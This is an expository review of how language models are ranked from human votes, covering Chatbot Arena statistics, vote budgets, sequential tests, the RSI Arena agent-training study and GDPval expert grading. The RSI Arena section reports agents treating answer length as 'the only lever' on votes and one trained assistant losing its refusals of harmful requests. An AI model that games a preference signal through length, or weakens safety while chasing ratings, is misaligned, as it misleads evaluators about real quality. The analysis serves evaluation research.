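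Larger savings are possible when a team only wants to know whether an updated model is worse than the old version, as is often the case. When both versions give the same answer, they are equally good on that input and nobody has to rate it. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses this to reduce the number of labels in proportion to the disagreement rate, so if the versions disagree on a tenth of the inputs, people need to provide only about a tenth of the labels. A judge model can direct people to the disagreements that look most suspicious, as long as every disagreement keeps some minimum chance of selection. With that minimum, a bad judge wastes labels but cannot invalidate the result. The method requires running both versions on every input, and it works best for classifications and short answers because two versions of a model seldom write the same essay.

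## Counting votes on Chatbot Arena

The best-known public ranking of language models comes from human votes. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site began in 2023 as a project of the research group LMSYS, and a company now runs it. According to Arena (2026), the main text leaderboard had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models on 22 November 2026. That is only about 102 votes per pair on average, since 427 models make 90,951 pairs, and the leading models are very close.

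### From votes to ratings

Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model and reports the scores on the scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds. If model A is D points ahead of model B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In November 2026, the top two models, both versions of Google's Gemini 4, scored 1,527 and 1,520 points. A lead of 7 points corresponds to a win rate of 51.0%. The top 15 models were within 34 points of one another, so the first should beat the fifteenth only 54.9% of the time.

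The fit also corrects for things that sway voters but have little to do with quality. In 2024 LMSYS (2024) introduced a version with extra terms for answer length and formatting (headers, bold text and lists):

log-odds that A wins = s_A − s_B + β × (difference in style)

The fit estimates β together with the scores, so a model gains less from writing longer answers. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two more terms of this kind. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two random models. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. The company preference gives a lasting advantage to companies whose models people already use, while the preference for the left favours no model in the long run if positions are random. Arena also removes votes where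 an answer reveals which model wrote it, and votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

The uncertainty of a rating depends mainly on the number of votes. For a model that faces evenly matched opponents with known ratings, the standard error is about 347/√n points after n votes. Arena lists a model once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. At 1,000 votes the 95% interval is about ±22 points, which is wider than the range of the top 15 models' ratings. The interval would be about twice as wide with 250 votes, so small arenas like the one in the next section can distinguish only models whose ratings differ a lot.

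Arena therefore gives each model a range of possible ranks, based on which confidence intervals overlap. *Arena-Rank*, from LMArena (an earlier name of the company), lists ten models' ratings from a dataset of about 140,000 votes. OpenAI's o3 was fourth, with an interval from 1,073 to 1,086. One of the other nine intervals was entirely above o3's, one was entirely below, and seven overlapped it, so o3 could rank anywhere from second to ninth among the ten.

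### Which models meet

Arena has changed its rule for pairing models several times. *UNICBE* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an early rule that favoured pairs where one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty of the win rate. A later rule, in LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, gave the ten highest-rated models a sampling weight of 3, so that visitors would get good answers, and the best model from each of the top ten providers a weight of 1.

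A public model's chance of selection is now "typically uniform", with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and visitors' experience. The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gave the examples of sampling new and leading models more often. Both make statistical sense, since new models have few votes and leading models are hard to separate. When fitting the ratings, Arena reweights the votes so that frequent pairings do not distort the results.

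Companies can also test unreleased models on the site under anonymous labels. These models may take part in up to 80% of battles, since at least 20% must be between two public models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of 2 million battles and 243 models, criticised this arrangement. It found that a few favoured companies had tested many private variants, released only the best one, and received far more of the data. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it sampled the best models more often regardless of who made them.

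Picking the highest-scoring of several variants inflates its score even if all are equally good. With ten equal variants and 1,000 votes each, the top score would be about 17 points too high on average, more than twice the current gap between first and second place. Arena still allows companies to test several variants, but it now marks a score as preliminary until the model has enough votes from after its release, which the selection does not inflate.

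### How many votes separate two models

Suppose A's true win rate against B is ½ + δ, where δ is the preference margin. After n votes, the observed win rate has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. A test at the usual 5% significance level declares a difference when the observed rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from one half. For the test to succeed 90% of the time (a power of 90%), the true rate has to be another 1.28 standard errors beyond that limit. This gives

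δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5 / √n, or n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

| True win rate | Gap in Arena rating | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 147 | 66 |
| 60% | 70 | 263 |
| 56% | 42 | 731 |
| 55% | 35 | 1,052 |
| 52% | 14 | 6,575 |
| 51% | 7 | 26,300 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. The formula counts only decisive votes between the two models, so if a quarter of voters declare a tie, getting 731 decisive votes takes 975 voters. Votes from matchups with other models also help, through the Bradley–Terry fit, but less efficiently. If A and B each face only opponents with known ratings, separating them takes about four times as many votes in total.

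Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applied the formula to 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each on Chatbot Arena. Six of the pairs (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less, so a reliable test of any of them needs at least 263 votes. Lee gives the threshold as 500 votes in one place and about 300 in another. The larger figure fits the six close pairs' median margin of 0.072, which would take about 506 votes to detect. The median margin across all 34 pairs was much larger, at 0.321, and takes only 26 votes to detect.

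With so few pairs, the true share of close ones could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 34%. The share is much higher among the models people most want to compare. All 105 pairs within Arena's current top 15 have expected win rates below 55%, based on their ratings. Close contests are also common outside chat. Lee found margins of 0.10 or less in 14.2% of comparisons between image generators and in 41% of comparisons on BigCodeArena, which runs the code models write.

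Lee recommends estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes, then using the formula to set the budget. In one example, the win rate in a pilot of 50 votes is 56%, for which the formula gives a budget of 731 votes. But the 95% interval for that pilot runs from 42% to 70%. The right budget could be as low as 66 votes, or the models could be equal, in which case no budget would be large enough. It is safer to decide what margin would matter in practice and budget for that. If the test then finds no difference, the models probably do not differ by that much. A negative result from a smaller budget is weak evidence. For example, a test with 500 votes would miss a true win rate of 56% about a quarter of the time.

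Lee also calculates that if all votes on a pair had a correlation of just 0.001, no number of votes could detect a 55% win rate with 90% power. That correlation is equivalent to a common error of about 1.6 percentage points in the win rate that more votes don't reduce. Lee found no sign of correlation between votes on the same prompt, but nearly every prompt had only one vote per pair, so there was little data to test for it. For the 51% win rate between Arena's top two models, a common error of about 0.3 points would be enough to prevent detection with the same power, however many people voted. At the top of the leaderboard, correcting for style and familiarity may therefore matter more than collecting another million votes.

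### Spreading votes over prompts

A project that pays for votes might hope to save some by using prompts that separate the models well. Lee proves a theorem about when this is possible. Suppose prompts fall into types, such as coding, translation and advice. Type i makes up a share w_i of normal use, the margin on it is δ_i, and it receives N_i of the B votes. Each vote provides evidence of about 2δ_i² that the models differ, so the total is

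2 × Σ N_i δ_i²

If the margin is the same for every type, the total is 2Bδ² however the project distributes its votes, so no allocation helps.

The theorem covers the case where the project does not know which types carry the signal. It fixes the average squared margin, μ = Σ w_i δ_i², and asks how badly an allocation can do. The worst case is that the whole signal lies in the type with the fewest votes relative to its share. The chance of a false alarm plus the chance of a miss is then at least

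½ × exp( −C × μ × min(N_i / w_i) )

where C is a constant. The smallest N_i / w_i can never exceed B, and it reaches B only when every type gets votes in proportion to its share. Proportional allocation is therefore the safest choice, up to constants.

The result is weaker than it sounds for methods that learn from early votes, because the worst case in the proof can depend on where the votes ended up. Real margins are fixed before anyone votes, so a method could learn which types matter and concentrate on those. Lee's second theorem shows that a two-stage method can do this when a few types account for most of the signal.

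For example, suppose coding makes up a tenth of all prompts, and A wins 66% of the time on coding and 50% on the other nine types. A's overall win rate is 51.6%, which takes about 10,300 votes to detect. A two-stage method could collect 30 votes on each type, keep the three types with the widest observed margins, and divide the remaining votes among them. If coding is one of the three, A wins 55.3% of the second-stage votes, so another 925 votes are enough, for a total of about 1,200. But with only 30 votes per type, coding would fail to make the top three about a quarter of the time. If A won 51.6% of the time on every type, screening would only waste votes.

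The two-stage method can show that two models differ on some kind of prompt, but not which one people prefer overall, because a model that wins on coding might lose by as much on advice.

Lee tested the method by replaying existing votes. On Chatbot Arena, where the types were broad groups such as prompt language, the method gave no improvement on average and sometimes did worse. A finer grouping might have worked better. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions with several human votes each, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference even between equal models, so both allocations were close to useless at those budgets.

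### Stopping when the winner is clear

The formula for n fixes the number of votes in advance. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a test that a team can check after every vote without the extra false alarms that repeated checking usually causes.

The test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on A at even odds. If the gambler expects A to win 60% of votes, a vote for A multiplies the money by 1.2 and a vote for B by 0.8. If A is no better than B, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. A second gambler bets on B in the same way. Voting stops when either gambler reaches $20, and the chance of naming the worse model is at most 5%.

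If A's true win rate is 60%, the first gambler's money grows by about 2% per vote and reaches $20 after about 149 votes on average, while the fixed test needs 263. Part of the difference comes from a looser standard, because either gambler could get lucky when the models are exactly equal. Raising the target to $40 restores the 5% limit for that case too and raises the average to about 183 votes. These figures assume the gambler already knows the right bet. In practice, the method estimates it from earlier votes, so it needs some extra votes.

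The method also chooses prompts, favouring those on which people are likely to clearly prefer the leading model. It weights each vote to correct for drawing some prompts more often than others. Suppose A wins 90% of votes on half the prompts and 30% on the other half, for an overall win rate of 60%. If those rates were known exactly, the method would draw prompts from the first half 56% of the time, and the average number of votes would fall from 149 to about 109.

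Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had Gemini 3.6 Flash predict people's preferences from the prompts and earlier votes, then used the predictions to choose prompts. They replayed votes from three datasets, one of them UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a model. Their method took fewer votes than uniform sampling in 57% to 59% of trials, though the margin of error for the main Arena dataset includes 50%. They do not report how many votes it saved, but the results fit Lee's finding that choosing prompts helps little on Arena. Prompts that split voters evenly don't show which model is better, and a rule that favoured prompts with the most uncertain outcome took fewer votes than uniform sampling in only 12% to 38% of trials.

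### Ranking many models

Ranking offers more room for savings because most pairs do not need a direct comparison. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use the pairwise test inside a standard sorting algorithm, which can place A above C without comparing them if A beats B and B beats C. To sort 46 models, merge sort compares at most 213 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

They also set a higher error tolerance for pairs that would take many votes to settle, especially if the models are so close that the wrong order would hardly matter. With quicksort, another sorting algorithm, this reduced the share of votes needed on the main Arena dataset from 15.0% to 9.7%. The next table shows the results for quicksort. Agreement is the average share of votes that match the ranking, with every pair of models counting equally. A random order scores about 50%.

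| Dataset | Models | Votes used | Agreement | Agreement, Bradley–Terry with all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 140,000 votes | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| Arena, 16,000 votes | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

On the largest Arena dataset, sorting lost 1.6 of the 12.6 points by which the full Bradley–Terry ranking beats a random order, or about an eighth of the benefit. The paper's table also lacks an important baseline, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to a random tenth of the votes, which might have done about as well as sorting. The saving of 78% to 93% is therefore relative to using every vote on record, which is more than a ranking needs.

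Sorting gives an order but no ratings, and it assumes that the order is consistent. Yuan and colleagues found 81 cycles of three models among 1.7 million Arena votes. Some of these cycles are probably noise, since the analysis included pairs with as few as 50 votes.

Their own method, UniCBE, aims for accurate ratings of all the models. For each new comparison, it multiplies three weights and selects the pair of models and the prompt with the highest product:

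- The first weight halves each time the pair has met, and each time either model has already answered the prompt in a comparison.
- The second is the current uncertainty of the pair's win rate.
- The third halves with every comparison that either model has had.

This gives a more even spread than random selection does. Yuan and colleagues tested UniCBE with 15 models and 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, using GPT-4o as the judge. It needed over 17% fewer comparisons than random selection to reach the same accuracy. It also did better in a small test with human votes from MT-Bench, though the results fluctuated more.

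UniCBE's saving exceeded 50% when testing started with 11 models and a new one joined every 2,000 comparisons. After the first 2,000, each of the 11 models has been in about 364 comparisons. Random selection would need about 2,200 more to give the twelfth model as many, because it includes that model in only one comparison in six, while a method that includes it in every comparison would need only 364. Arena may already get some of this benefit if it still samples new models more often, so it should not expect UniCBE to halve the number of votes it needs.

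UniCBE and the prompt-selection method both need prompts to choose from. On Arena, visitors write the prompts, so the site can choose only which models answer. Both methods are better suited to a company that commissions its own evaluation.

### Finding the best model

A buyer who wants only the best model does not need to know whether another is 40th or 41st. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best Arm Identification via Dueling Feedback*, assume that one model beats every other and look for the cheapest way to identify it. Showing that a model loses to any other model, even one that is not the best, is enough to rule it out.

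They count the cost of running the models, which varies a lot. The median cost per task on Arena's leaderboard ranges from about $0.01 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to $0.46 for Claude Fable 5.1. Suppose an answer from A, the best model, costs 19 cents, and answers from B and C cost 1 cent each. C loses to A 70% of the time and to B 60% of the time. For a 1% chance of error, their formula gives these minimum costs for ruling out C:

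| Comparison | Votes | Cost of answers |
|---|---|---|
| C against A | 39 | $7.82 |
| C against B | 160 | $3.20 |

The cheaper comparison needs four times as many votes. This may suit Arena, whose voters are unpaid volunteers, but for a project that pays its judges, comparing C with A is cheaper overall if each vote costs more than about 4 cents. The same formula accounts for this if the project adds the price of a vote to the cost of each comparison.

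On Arena data for text, images, vision and search, the method consistently cost less than a version that ignored prices, though Gharat and colleagues do not give the percentage saved. They set the allowed chance of error at one in ten billion, which by their formula costs about 13 times as much as allowing 5%. The method's guarantee of lowest cost applies only as the allowed error approaches zero, so its advantage at ordinary error rates could be different.

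### Choosing prompts that separate models

Another way to save votes is to ask harder questions to widen the margin between models. In 2025 Arena introduced a leaderboard based only on expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total, and reported that these prompts separated models more sharply. But the filter discards 94.5% of the votes, and by the sample-size formula, the margin has to be 4.3 times as wide to make up for the loss. If a model beats its rival 51% of the time on all prompts, it has to win at least 54.3% of the time on expert prompts for the filter to improve the test. Filtering by subject has the same drawback. On the same day in November, the software and IT category had 3,086,586 votes, a third of the total, and Arena (2026) put its top two models one point apart. Separating those two by direct comparison would take about 1.3 million votes.

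A project that commissions votes does not have this problem, because it can spend its whole budget on hard prompts. Lee argues that MT-Bench, with its curated questions, makes differences easier to detect than Chatbot Arena does. But the median margin was smaller on MT-Bench (0.285) than on Arena (0.321), and 20% of MT-Bench's 15 pairs were close, compared with 17.6% on Arena. The two sets contained different pairs of models, so neither comparison is conclusive.

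Lee reports that, for model pairs that appeared in both Arena and MT-Bench, win rates varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena. But an Arena prompt usually had only one vote per pair, so its win rate was either 0% or 100%, and any disagreement between voters counted as a difference between prompts. MT-Bench averaged several votes per question, which reduced this noise. Some of the difference would therefore appear even if the two sets of prompts were equally varied.

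A model can win on curated prompts, such as difficult reasoning questions, and still be worse at the everyday requests that make up most of its use. Lee warns that margins from curated benchmarks may not carry over to open-ended use, so a team that uses them to plan how many votes to collect may collect too few.

A small fixed set of questions also limits precision. MT-Bench has 80, and Lee's estimate of how much win rates vary between them implies a standard error of 2.9 percentage points even with unlimited votes. A model's true win rate has to be at least 59% for a test to have 90% power to show that the model is better on questions of this kind in general, not just on these 80. Arena largely avoids this limit because nearly every vote comes with a new prompt.

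## Ten AI agents and a few hundred votes each: RSI Arena

The votes that rank models can also be used to train them. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with AI agents in charge of the training. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, though these agents trained a separate, smaller model rather than themselves.

Ten frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, each had to turn the same 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model into an assistant. A base model can continue a text but has not learned to answer requests. The agents chose their data, wrote their training code and picked the final version. All ten produced working assistants. People then compared these with one another and with a reference, NVIDIA Instruct, which is NVIDIA's own assistant built on the same base model, without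 knowing which was which. In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own assistant and tried to improve it.

### Computing time and votes

| Budget per agent | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 days | 3 days |
| GPU-hours | 1,000 | 500 |
| Credit for model calls | $300 | $150 |
| Human comparisons to learn from | None | 213 to 276 |

Most agents did not use all their computing time, and those that used more did not get better ratings (a correlation of −0.21 in the first stage). Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, having used 19 GPU-hours, yet people rated its assistant above those of two agents that had used about 1,000 GPU-hours.

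The votes were few compared with the existing data. GLM-5.3, for example, had already used 912,615 public example answers and 290,635 public preference pairs. But the new votes compared the assistant's own recent answers, and such comparisons were part of why online RLHF was efficient in Asghari and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments, however, used about 20,000 choices, roughly 80 times as many as each agent received here.

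The whole study used about 13,000 GPU-hours and $5,000 of model calls and other expenses. At cloud GPU prices, the total would be about $47,000, which implies $3.23 per GPU-hour. Huang and colleagues do not mention paying the voters. At $1 to $10 per vote, the 3,129 votes across both stages would have cost between $3,129 and $31,290. The agents' work in the second stage cost about $9,800 at the same GPU price, so the 1,685 first-stage votes would have cost more than that work only if voters were paid almost $6 or more per vote. Each vote between two agents' assistants went to both agents, so those votes counted twice.

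### From 1,685 votes to 795

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 1,685 | 1,444 |
| Rejected by checks | 394 | 125 |
| Accepted | 1,291 | 1,319 |
| Accepted, but with web search | 496 | 223 |
| Used for the ratings | 795 | 1,096 |

The checks rejected 23% of votes in the first stage and 9% in the second. For comparison, the filters Arena described in July 2025 removed about 10% of votes because the voter repeated a very common prompt and less than 4% because the voter tried to make a model reveal its identity.

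The ratings also left out battles in which the assistants could search the web. Arena had found that style affects votes differently in those battles, so including them could distort an adjustment for style. Only 47% of the votes cast in the first stage counted towards the ratings. At $1 per vote, each vote that counted would have cost $2.12. The agents still received the search votes as feedback. About 22% of the accepted votes were ties or verdicts that both answers were bad, which gave the agents no preferred answer to learn from.

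The researchers began by pairing models uniformly and later switched to pairing close rivals. According to the first-stage ratings without a style adjustment, Astra's assistant should beat DeepSeek's 89% of the time, so a vote between two equal models provides about 2.6 times as much information about the ratings as a vote between those two. Pairing close rivals is less suitable for collecting training data, because DPO learned most from pairs with a wide gap in quality in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, and close rivals probably produce fewer of those.

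Even with better pairing, 795 votes among 11 models leave wide intervals. In the first stage, the 95% interval was roughly ±45 points for most of the agents' assistants and ±105 for NVIDIA Instruct. That was enough to separate Astra's assistant, at 1,095, from DeepSeek's, at 887, but not to order the assistants in second to fifth place among the agents, which were within 36 points of one another. More than half of the accepted first-stage votes (701) came on a single day, so an unusual group of voters that day could have affected all the ratings, and the intervals would not reflect it.

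### Longer answers win

In the first stage, voters chose the longer answer in 72% of the 999 decisive votes on pairs of answers that differed in length. They chose it 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% of the time when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

The researchers adjusted for this with Arena's correction for length and formatting. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, base its length term on

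(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the sum makes the measure relative. A difference of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) gives 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20 tokens long.

Without the adjustment, NVIDIA Instruct led Astra's assistant by 1,182 points to 1,161. The adjustment brought them nearly level, with Astra's assistant at 1,095 and NVIDIA Instruct at 1,094. It also narrowed the range of scores among the agents' assistants from 365 points to 208.

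Li and colleagues call their analysis "still observational". It cannot show how much of the preference for long answers is superficial, because a longer answer may also be more complete. DeepSeek's assistant, the lowest-rated, gave answers of fewer than 150 characters 21% of the time, and some of those answers probably deserved to lose. Even after the adjustment, assistants with longer typical answers tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.72. Either those assistants were better or the adjustment removed only part of the effect of length.

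The estimated effects also changed a lot between the stages. The coefficient for length rose from 0.17 to 0.39, and the one for bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. By contrast, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found fairly stable style effects over time, with 140,000 battles in its latest dataset. RSI Arena's smaller samples probably explain some of the change, but the second stage also used different assistants and questions.

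### A test with 121 more votes

At the end of the second stage, the order of the leading models was still unclear, so the researchers ran a short extra round. It had only three models, the assistants trained by Astra and DeepSeek and NVIDIA Instruct, and it brought in 121 accepted votes:

| Battle | Decisive votes | Probability of a split this uneven if the two were equal |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Instruct against Astra's | 39 to 18 | 0.75% |
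| NVIDIA Instruct against DeepSeek's | 17 to 6 | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek's against Astra's | 18 to 10 | 18% |

The first probability comes from treating each of the 57 decisive votes as a coin toss. Heads would come up 28.5 times on average, and the chance of 39 or more is 0.375%. Doubling this to include equally uneven results in the other direction gives 0.75%, and multiplying by three to allow for the three comparisons in the round gives about 2%. NVIDIA Instruct's win rate was 68%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 79%.

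People preferred NVIDIA Instruct's answers to those of Astra's assistant. But after the adjustment for style, Astra's assistant had a final rating of 1,061 to NVIDIA Instruct's 1,054, and it was ahead in only 58% of random resamples of the votes. Whether the best agent matched NVIDIA depends on whether length and formatting count as part of a good answer. More votes would not settle that, but an experiment that varied the length and formatting of otherwise equivalent answers could help.

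The extra round shows the benefit of concentrating votes on one question. It gave 65 votes to a single pair, whereas spreading 1,291 votes evenly over the 55 pairs of 11 models would give each pair about 23.

### What the agents did with their votes

For each battle, an agent received the questions, both models' answers and the vote, but not the other model's name. Huang and colleagues did not tell the agents about any patterns in the votes, such as the preference for longer answers. The table below shows how each agent used its votes and how its assistant changed. Each gap is the assistant's style-adjusted rating minus NVIDIA Instruct's rating in the same stage.

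| Agent | Use of votes | Median answer, tokens | Gap to NVIDIA Instruct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Imitated preferred answers | 61 → 508 | −207 → −35 | +172 |
| Step 5 Preview | Imitated preferred answers | 326 → 322 | −160 → −62 | +98 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | Did not train on them | 342 → 460 | −92 → −24 | +68 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Imitated preferred answers | 269 → 375 | −156 → −96 | +60 |
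| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Preference pairs | 358 → 382 | −113 → −68 | +45 |
| Grok 4.7 | Preference pairs | 454 → 401 | −56 → −46 | +10 |
| GLM-5.3 | Imitated preferred answers | 523 → 414 | −70 → −61 | +9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Rewrote answers | 519 → 305 | +1 → +7 | +6 |
| Kimi K3 | Preference pairs | 394 → 468 | −112 → −125 | −13 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Preference pairs | 335 → 322 | −69 → −83 | −14 |

Four agents used the votes as preference pairs, as in DPO, usually mixed with other data. Gemini 3.8 Flash trained on 3,950 pairs, 920 of them from its battles. It had no more than 276 battles, so it must have used some of them several times. Kimi K3 paired each preferred answer with a new answer from its own assistant and treated the new answer as worse, although nobody had compared the two.

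Four other agents trained their assistants to imitate the preferred answers. GLM-5.3 tried preference pairs first and dropped them. It then repeated 140 winning answers 40 times among more general data, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repeated its winning answers 60 times. When an assistant lost a battle, the winning answer came from another model, which could be NVIDIA Instruct. Imitating that answer can therefore teach a weak assistant to write like a stronger one, and some of the benefit might remain if the agent had the other models' answers but no votes.

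Astra used its feedback to find faults and then corrected them itself. It wrote 76 improved answers from 170 battles, then trained on these and 988 of its assistant's earlier answers in less than one GPU-hour. On 43 battles kept out of training, it counted 20 wins, 13 losses and 10 ties for the new version against the earlier one, a difference well within chance.

Other agents also kept some votes for testing, with DeepSeek keeping 65 and GLM 29. An agreement rate measured on 29 votes has a standard error of about nine percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a serious failure but not a small improvement. Keeping more votes for testing would have made the tests more precise but left fewer for training.

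The agents that imitated answers gained 85 points on average, and those that used preference pairs gained seven. This is weak evidence that imitation works better with so few votes, because three of the four imitators started with the lowest-rated assistants. Those assistants had obvious faults, which left more room for improvement, and low first ratings are also more likely to be partly bad luck. The fourth imitator, GLM-5.3, gained only nine points.

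### Did the votes help?

Eight of the ten assistants narrowed their gap to NVIDIA Instruct, and the median gain was 28 points. If each assistant had been equally likely to gain or lose, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur 11% of the time. This calculation treats the ten results as independent, but all ten gaps are measured against the same reference.

NVIDIA Instruct's first-stage rating had a standard error of about 54 points. The assistants' average gap to NVIDIA Instruct shrank by 44 points, from 103 to 59, so an overestimate of that first rating could account for the whole average improvement. If the true rating was 11 points lower than the estimate, only five assistants narrowed their gap. NVIDIA Instruct should have received a larger share of the votes, because it was the reference and more votes on it would have made all ten comparisons more precise.

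DeepSeek's gain is too large to explain this way. Its assistant moved from 104 points below the average of the ten to 24 points above it. This change is about three standard errors and does not depend on the reference. The agent also changed the system prompt, the instructions the assistant receives before every conversation, and the typical length of its answers rose more than eightfold. The preference for longer answers was easy to find because, by Lee's sample-size formula, about 54 decisive votes are enough to detect a 72% win rate, and DeepSeek had 230 battles. A few hundred votes are enough to reveal a fault this large but far too few to teach an assistant how to answer every kind of question.

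At least one agent concluded from its feedback that length was "the only lever" on votes. Another chose its prompts and training checkpoints with a reward model that it had found predicted votes about as well as length alone. But Step 5 Preview's assistant gained 98 points with almost no change in length, and Astra's kept its place with much shorter answers, so some agents may have found other improvements.

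Any of these gains could also have come from the extra three days and 500 GPU-hours. No agent had the same time and computing without votes, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons "do not isolate the effect of human feedback". MiniMax M3.1 Flash is the closest to a control. It trained on its assistant's own answers to public chat prompts and maths problems instead of its battles, and its gain of 68 points was the third largest. This is only one agent, and it did have access to the votes, but its result shows that training on them was not necessary for a large gain.

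A better experiment would give two copies of each agent the same extra time but give votes to only one, then have people compare the two resulting assistants directly. If the votes were worth 28 points, the assistant trained with them would win 54% of the time. Detecting that advantage would take about 1,600 decisive votes across all ten pairs, more than the 1,002 collected in the second stage. A third copy, given the other models' answers but no votes, could show how much of any benefit came from imitation.

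### Better ratings, worse refusals

MiniMax's assistant also became much more willing to help with harmful requests. Its score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a model gives with such requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5 (lower is safer). Training on votes cannot have caused this, because the agent did not train on them. The agent's own training data is a more likely cause, since further training on harmless material can weaken a model's refusals. The scores of the assistants trained by DeepSeek, Gemini and Muse, which did learn from votes, improved by 7 to 11 points.

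The problem was hard to see in the votes. In the first stage, Grok's assistant had the second-highest rating among the agents' assistants, although it refused only 63% of StrongREJECT's harmful requests, compared with 99% for NVIDIA Instruct. Voters mostly asked for analysis, explanations, facts, advice and the like, and a model can answer those well while still helping with requests it should refuse. The agents' instructions did not mention safety either. The share of the gap to NVIDIA Instruct that MiniMax's assistant closed on capability benchmarks also fell from 57% to 39%, partly because the assistant stopped putting its answers in the required format. An agent that selected its final version by votes alone could have missed both problems.

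## Benchmarks and proofs that need expert graders

Any visitor to Arena can vote on a chat answer, but judging a factory layout or a mathematical proof takes training and far more time. The expense of each judgement limits what a benchmark can include. For its GDPval benchmark, OpenAI paid professionals to compare work on only a sixth of the tasks. Google DeepMind had a model reject most of its system's proofs before mathematicians read any. A study of audio models cut a test of 16,000 examples to 50, then asked 776 people to rate the models in conversation.

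### 109 minutes per comparison

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can do professional work on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience turned work from their own careers into 1,320 tasks, covering 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. In one task, the audio technician of a touring band has to draw a one-page plan of the stage, with every microphone, amplifier and monitor. The professionals also supplied a finished piece of work for each task. Reviewers went over each task about five times, so the benchmark took some 6,600 reviews before anyone graded a model.

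A professional from the same occupation grades a model by reading the request and its files, then ranking two or more unlabelled pieces of work, including the human one. Every occupation had at least five qualified professionals, or at least 220 in total, and OpenAI recruited more for the grading. It was sometimes easy to guess who had produced a piece, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok sometimes gave its own name.

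The first time a professional graded a given task, it took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at median wages, compared with under two minutes for the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*. At GDPval's prices, the number of tasks and the number of readings per task both have to stay small. OpenAI had professionals grade only 220 tasks, five per occupation, which it also released to the public. Each model attempted every task three times and three professionals graded each attempt, for nine comparisons per task. The next table applies the 109 minutes and $86 to that design and to some alternatives:

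| Design | Comparisons per model | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 tasks, one comparison each | 220 | 400 | $18,920 |
| 220 tasks, nine each (as run) | 1,980 | 3,597 | $170,280 |
| 1,320 tasks, one each | 1,320 | 2,398 | $113,520 |
| 1,320 tasks, nine each | 11,880 | 21,582 | $1,021,680 |

The estimated hours are probably too high, because a professional who ranks several pieces of work together reads the task only once. The estimated wages are probably too low for people this experienced. Without adjusting for either, the estimated cost of grading the seven models in the study is about $1.2 million.

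Grading each of the 1,320 tasks once would have taken a third fewer comparisons than OpenAI's design, which used nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, and would probably have given a more accurate overall win rate. If a model's true win rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the standard error is 1.4 points with one comparison per task and 2.2 points with OpenAI's design. Repeated grading does show how much professionals disagree, and later readings of a familiar task should be quicker. But the paper also charts win rates by occupation, and under the same assumption each of these, based on only five tasks, has a standard error of about 15 points.

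Budget also limited which occupations GDPval covers. Patwardhan and colleagues explain in the conference version of the paper that they could not afford to include every industry, or every occupation within an industry, so they chose those with the largest economic contribution.

Two professionals who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, with a tie against a win counting as half agreement. If one piece of work in each pair were better and graders made independent mistakes, that rate would imply that each grader would pick the better one 82% of the time, and a majority of three would pick it 92% of the time. Some of the disagreement is presumably a difference in taste, which more graders would average but not remove. When other professionals re-examined tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred its work in 23% of their ratings and judged it bad or catastrophic in another 29%, but a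 win rate counts even a catastrophic loss the same as a narrow one.

The time it takes to judge work also limits what a model is worth to the people who use it. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times as fast as professionals, who needed 404 minutes on average. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who checks the model's work and redoes it if it is not good enough. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the average time is

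4 minutes (model) + 109 minutes (checking) + 61% × 404 minutes (redoing) ≈ 360 minutes

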